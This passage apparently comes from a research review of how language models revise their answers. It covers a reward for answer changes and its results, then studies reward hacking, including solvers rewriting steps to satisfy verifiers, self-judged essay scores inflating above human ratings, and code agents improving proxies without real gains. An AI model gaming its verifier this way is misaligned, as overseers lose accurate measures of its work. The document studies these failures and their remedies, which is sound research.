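| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the reward by 1.6, while correcting a wrong answer raises it by 1.1. Changing an answer therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of correcting a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the chance of losing a right one. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the two changes would count equally.

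Xu and colleagues randomly choose whether the message is opposing, neutral or supportive, so the solver can't learn to change its answer whenever someone objects. But the messages come from templates and contain nothing about the particular question. ReCrit therefore trains the solver to decide for itself whether an answer needs changing, and does not directly test whether the solver can tell a valid explanation from a false one.

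Across three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, accuracy after the message rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. The next table shows the larger model's results as the parts of the method are added one at a time. The middle columns are percentages of all questions.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy after the message |
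|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward based on both answers | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| With separate weights for the four outcomes | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a final model call to settle the answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

The reward worked as intended. Without the final call, the model corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model and lost fewer right ones. Adding the call raised both numbers. It uses a separately trained model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. That amounts to another attempt at the problem, so 53.0% is a fairer measure of the new reward's effect. It still exceeds the 48.9% that Xu and colleagues report for Critique-GRPO.

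With the final call included, harmful flips became more common than in the untrained models. For the smaller model on the chemistry questions, they rose from 1.5% to 6.0% of all questions, while corrections rose from 1.0% to 16.5%. The complete system is therefore more accurate, but a user who challenges a right answer is more likely to get a wrong one.

### Higher scores without better solutions

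A revision can also pass the verifier without fixing the error. If the verifier flags a step as unclear, the solver can rewrite the step until it is no longer flagged, even if the argument still fails. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of code for drawing diagrams, describes such wrong approvals as a cause of stopping too early.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) documented the problem early in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as author and judge. Human annotators rated the essays on the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high when the human ratings fell in the last round. Human ratings continued to improve only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

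A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as judge. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This supports giving each draft to a fresh verifier, as the proof systems described earlier do. But essays have no right answer, so the evidence for reasoning has to come from later work.

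In Wu and Raghunathan's loop, an untrained critic's scores likewise rose while accuracy on mathematics did not. Programs can also be misleading verifiers. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly optimized code against a proxy for performance. The proxy improved while performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of the runs on GPU code and 46.8% of those on algorithm design.

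*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far a judge's approval can exceed accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and trained on the ones it approved. This is training rather than revision, but it also rewards satisfying an imperfect judge. The share of approved answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. With normal reasoning, the final gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

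The size of the gap follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake:

> approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can therefore be at most 1 minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 20% of the time, a judge can overstate its performance by up to 80 percentage points, compared with only 5 if it is right 95% of the time. The possible overstatement is largest on hard problems, where revision can also help most.

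Adding more judges helped little. Even when judges from three model families had to approve an answer unanimously, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Telling the judge to recompute the solution did not help either, as the judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, the rate fell to 1.2%. Using this judge as the training reward also prevented the inflation.

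The remedy works because an independent judge approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. This limit offers much less protection on problems that the judge usually gets wrong. The method also requires answers that the judge can compare directly, which excludes most proofs.

Other changes to the judge have had mixed results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer learned to use keywords that a judge favoured, because this raised the score more easily than improving the work did. A separate attempt to calibrate a judge of code quality used expert labels for 54 software repositories. Four rounds of stricter definitions and added checks did not help, and the only improvement came from making the judge write its reasons before its score.
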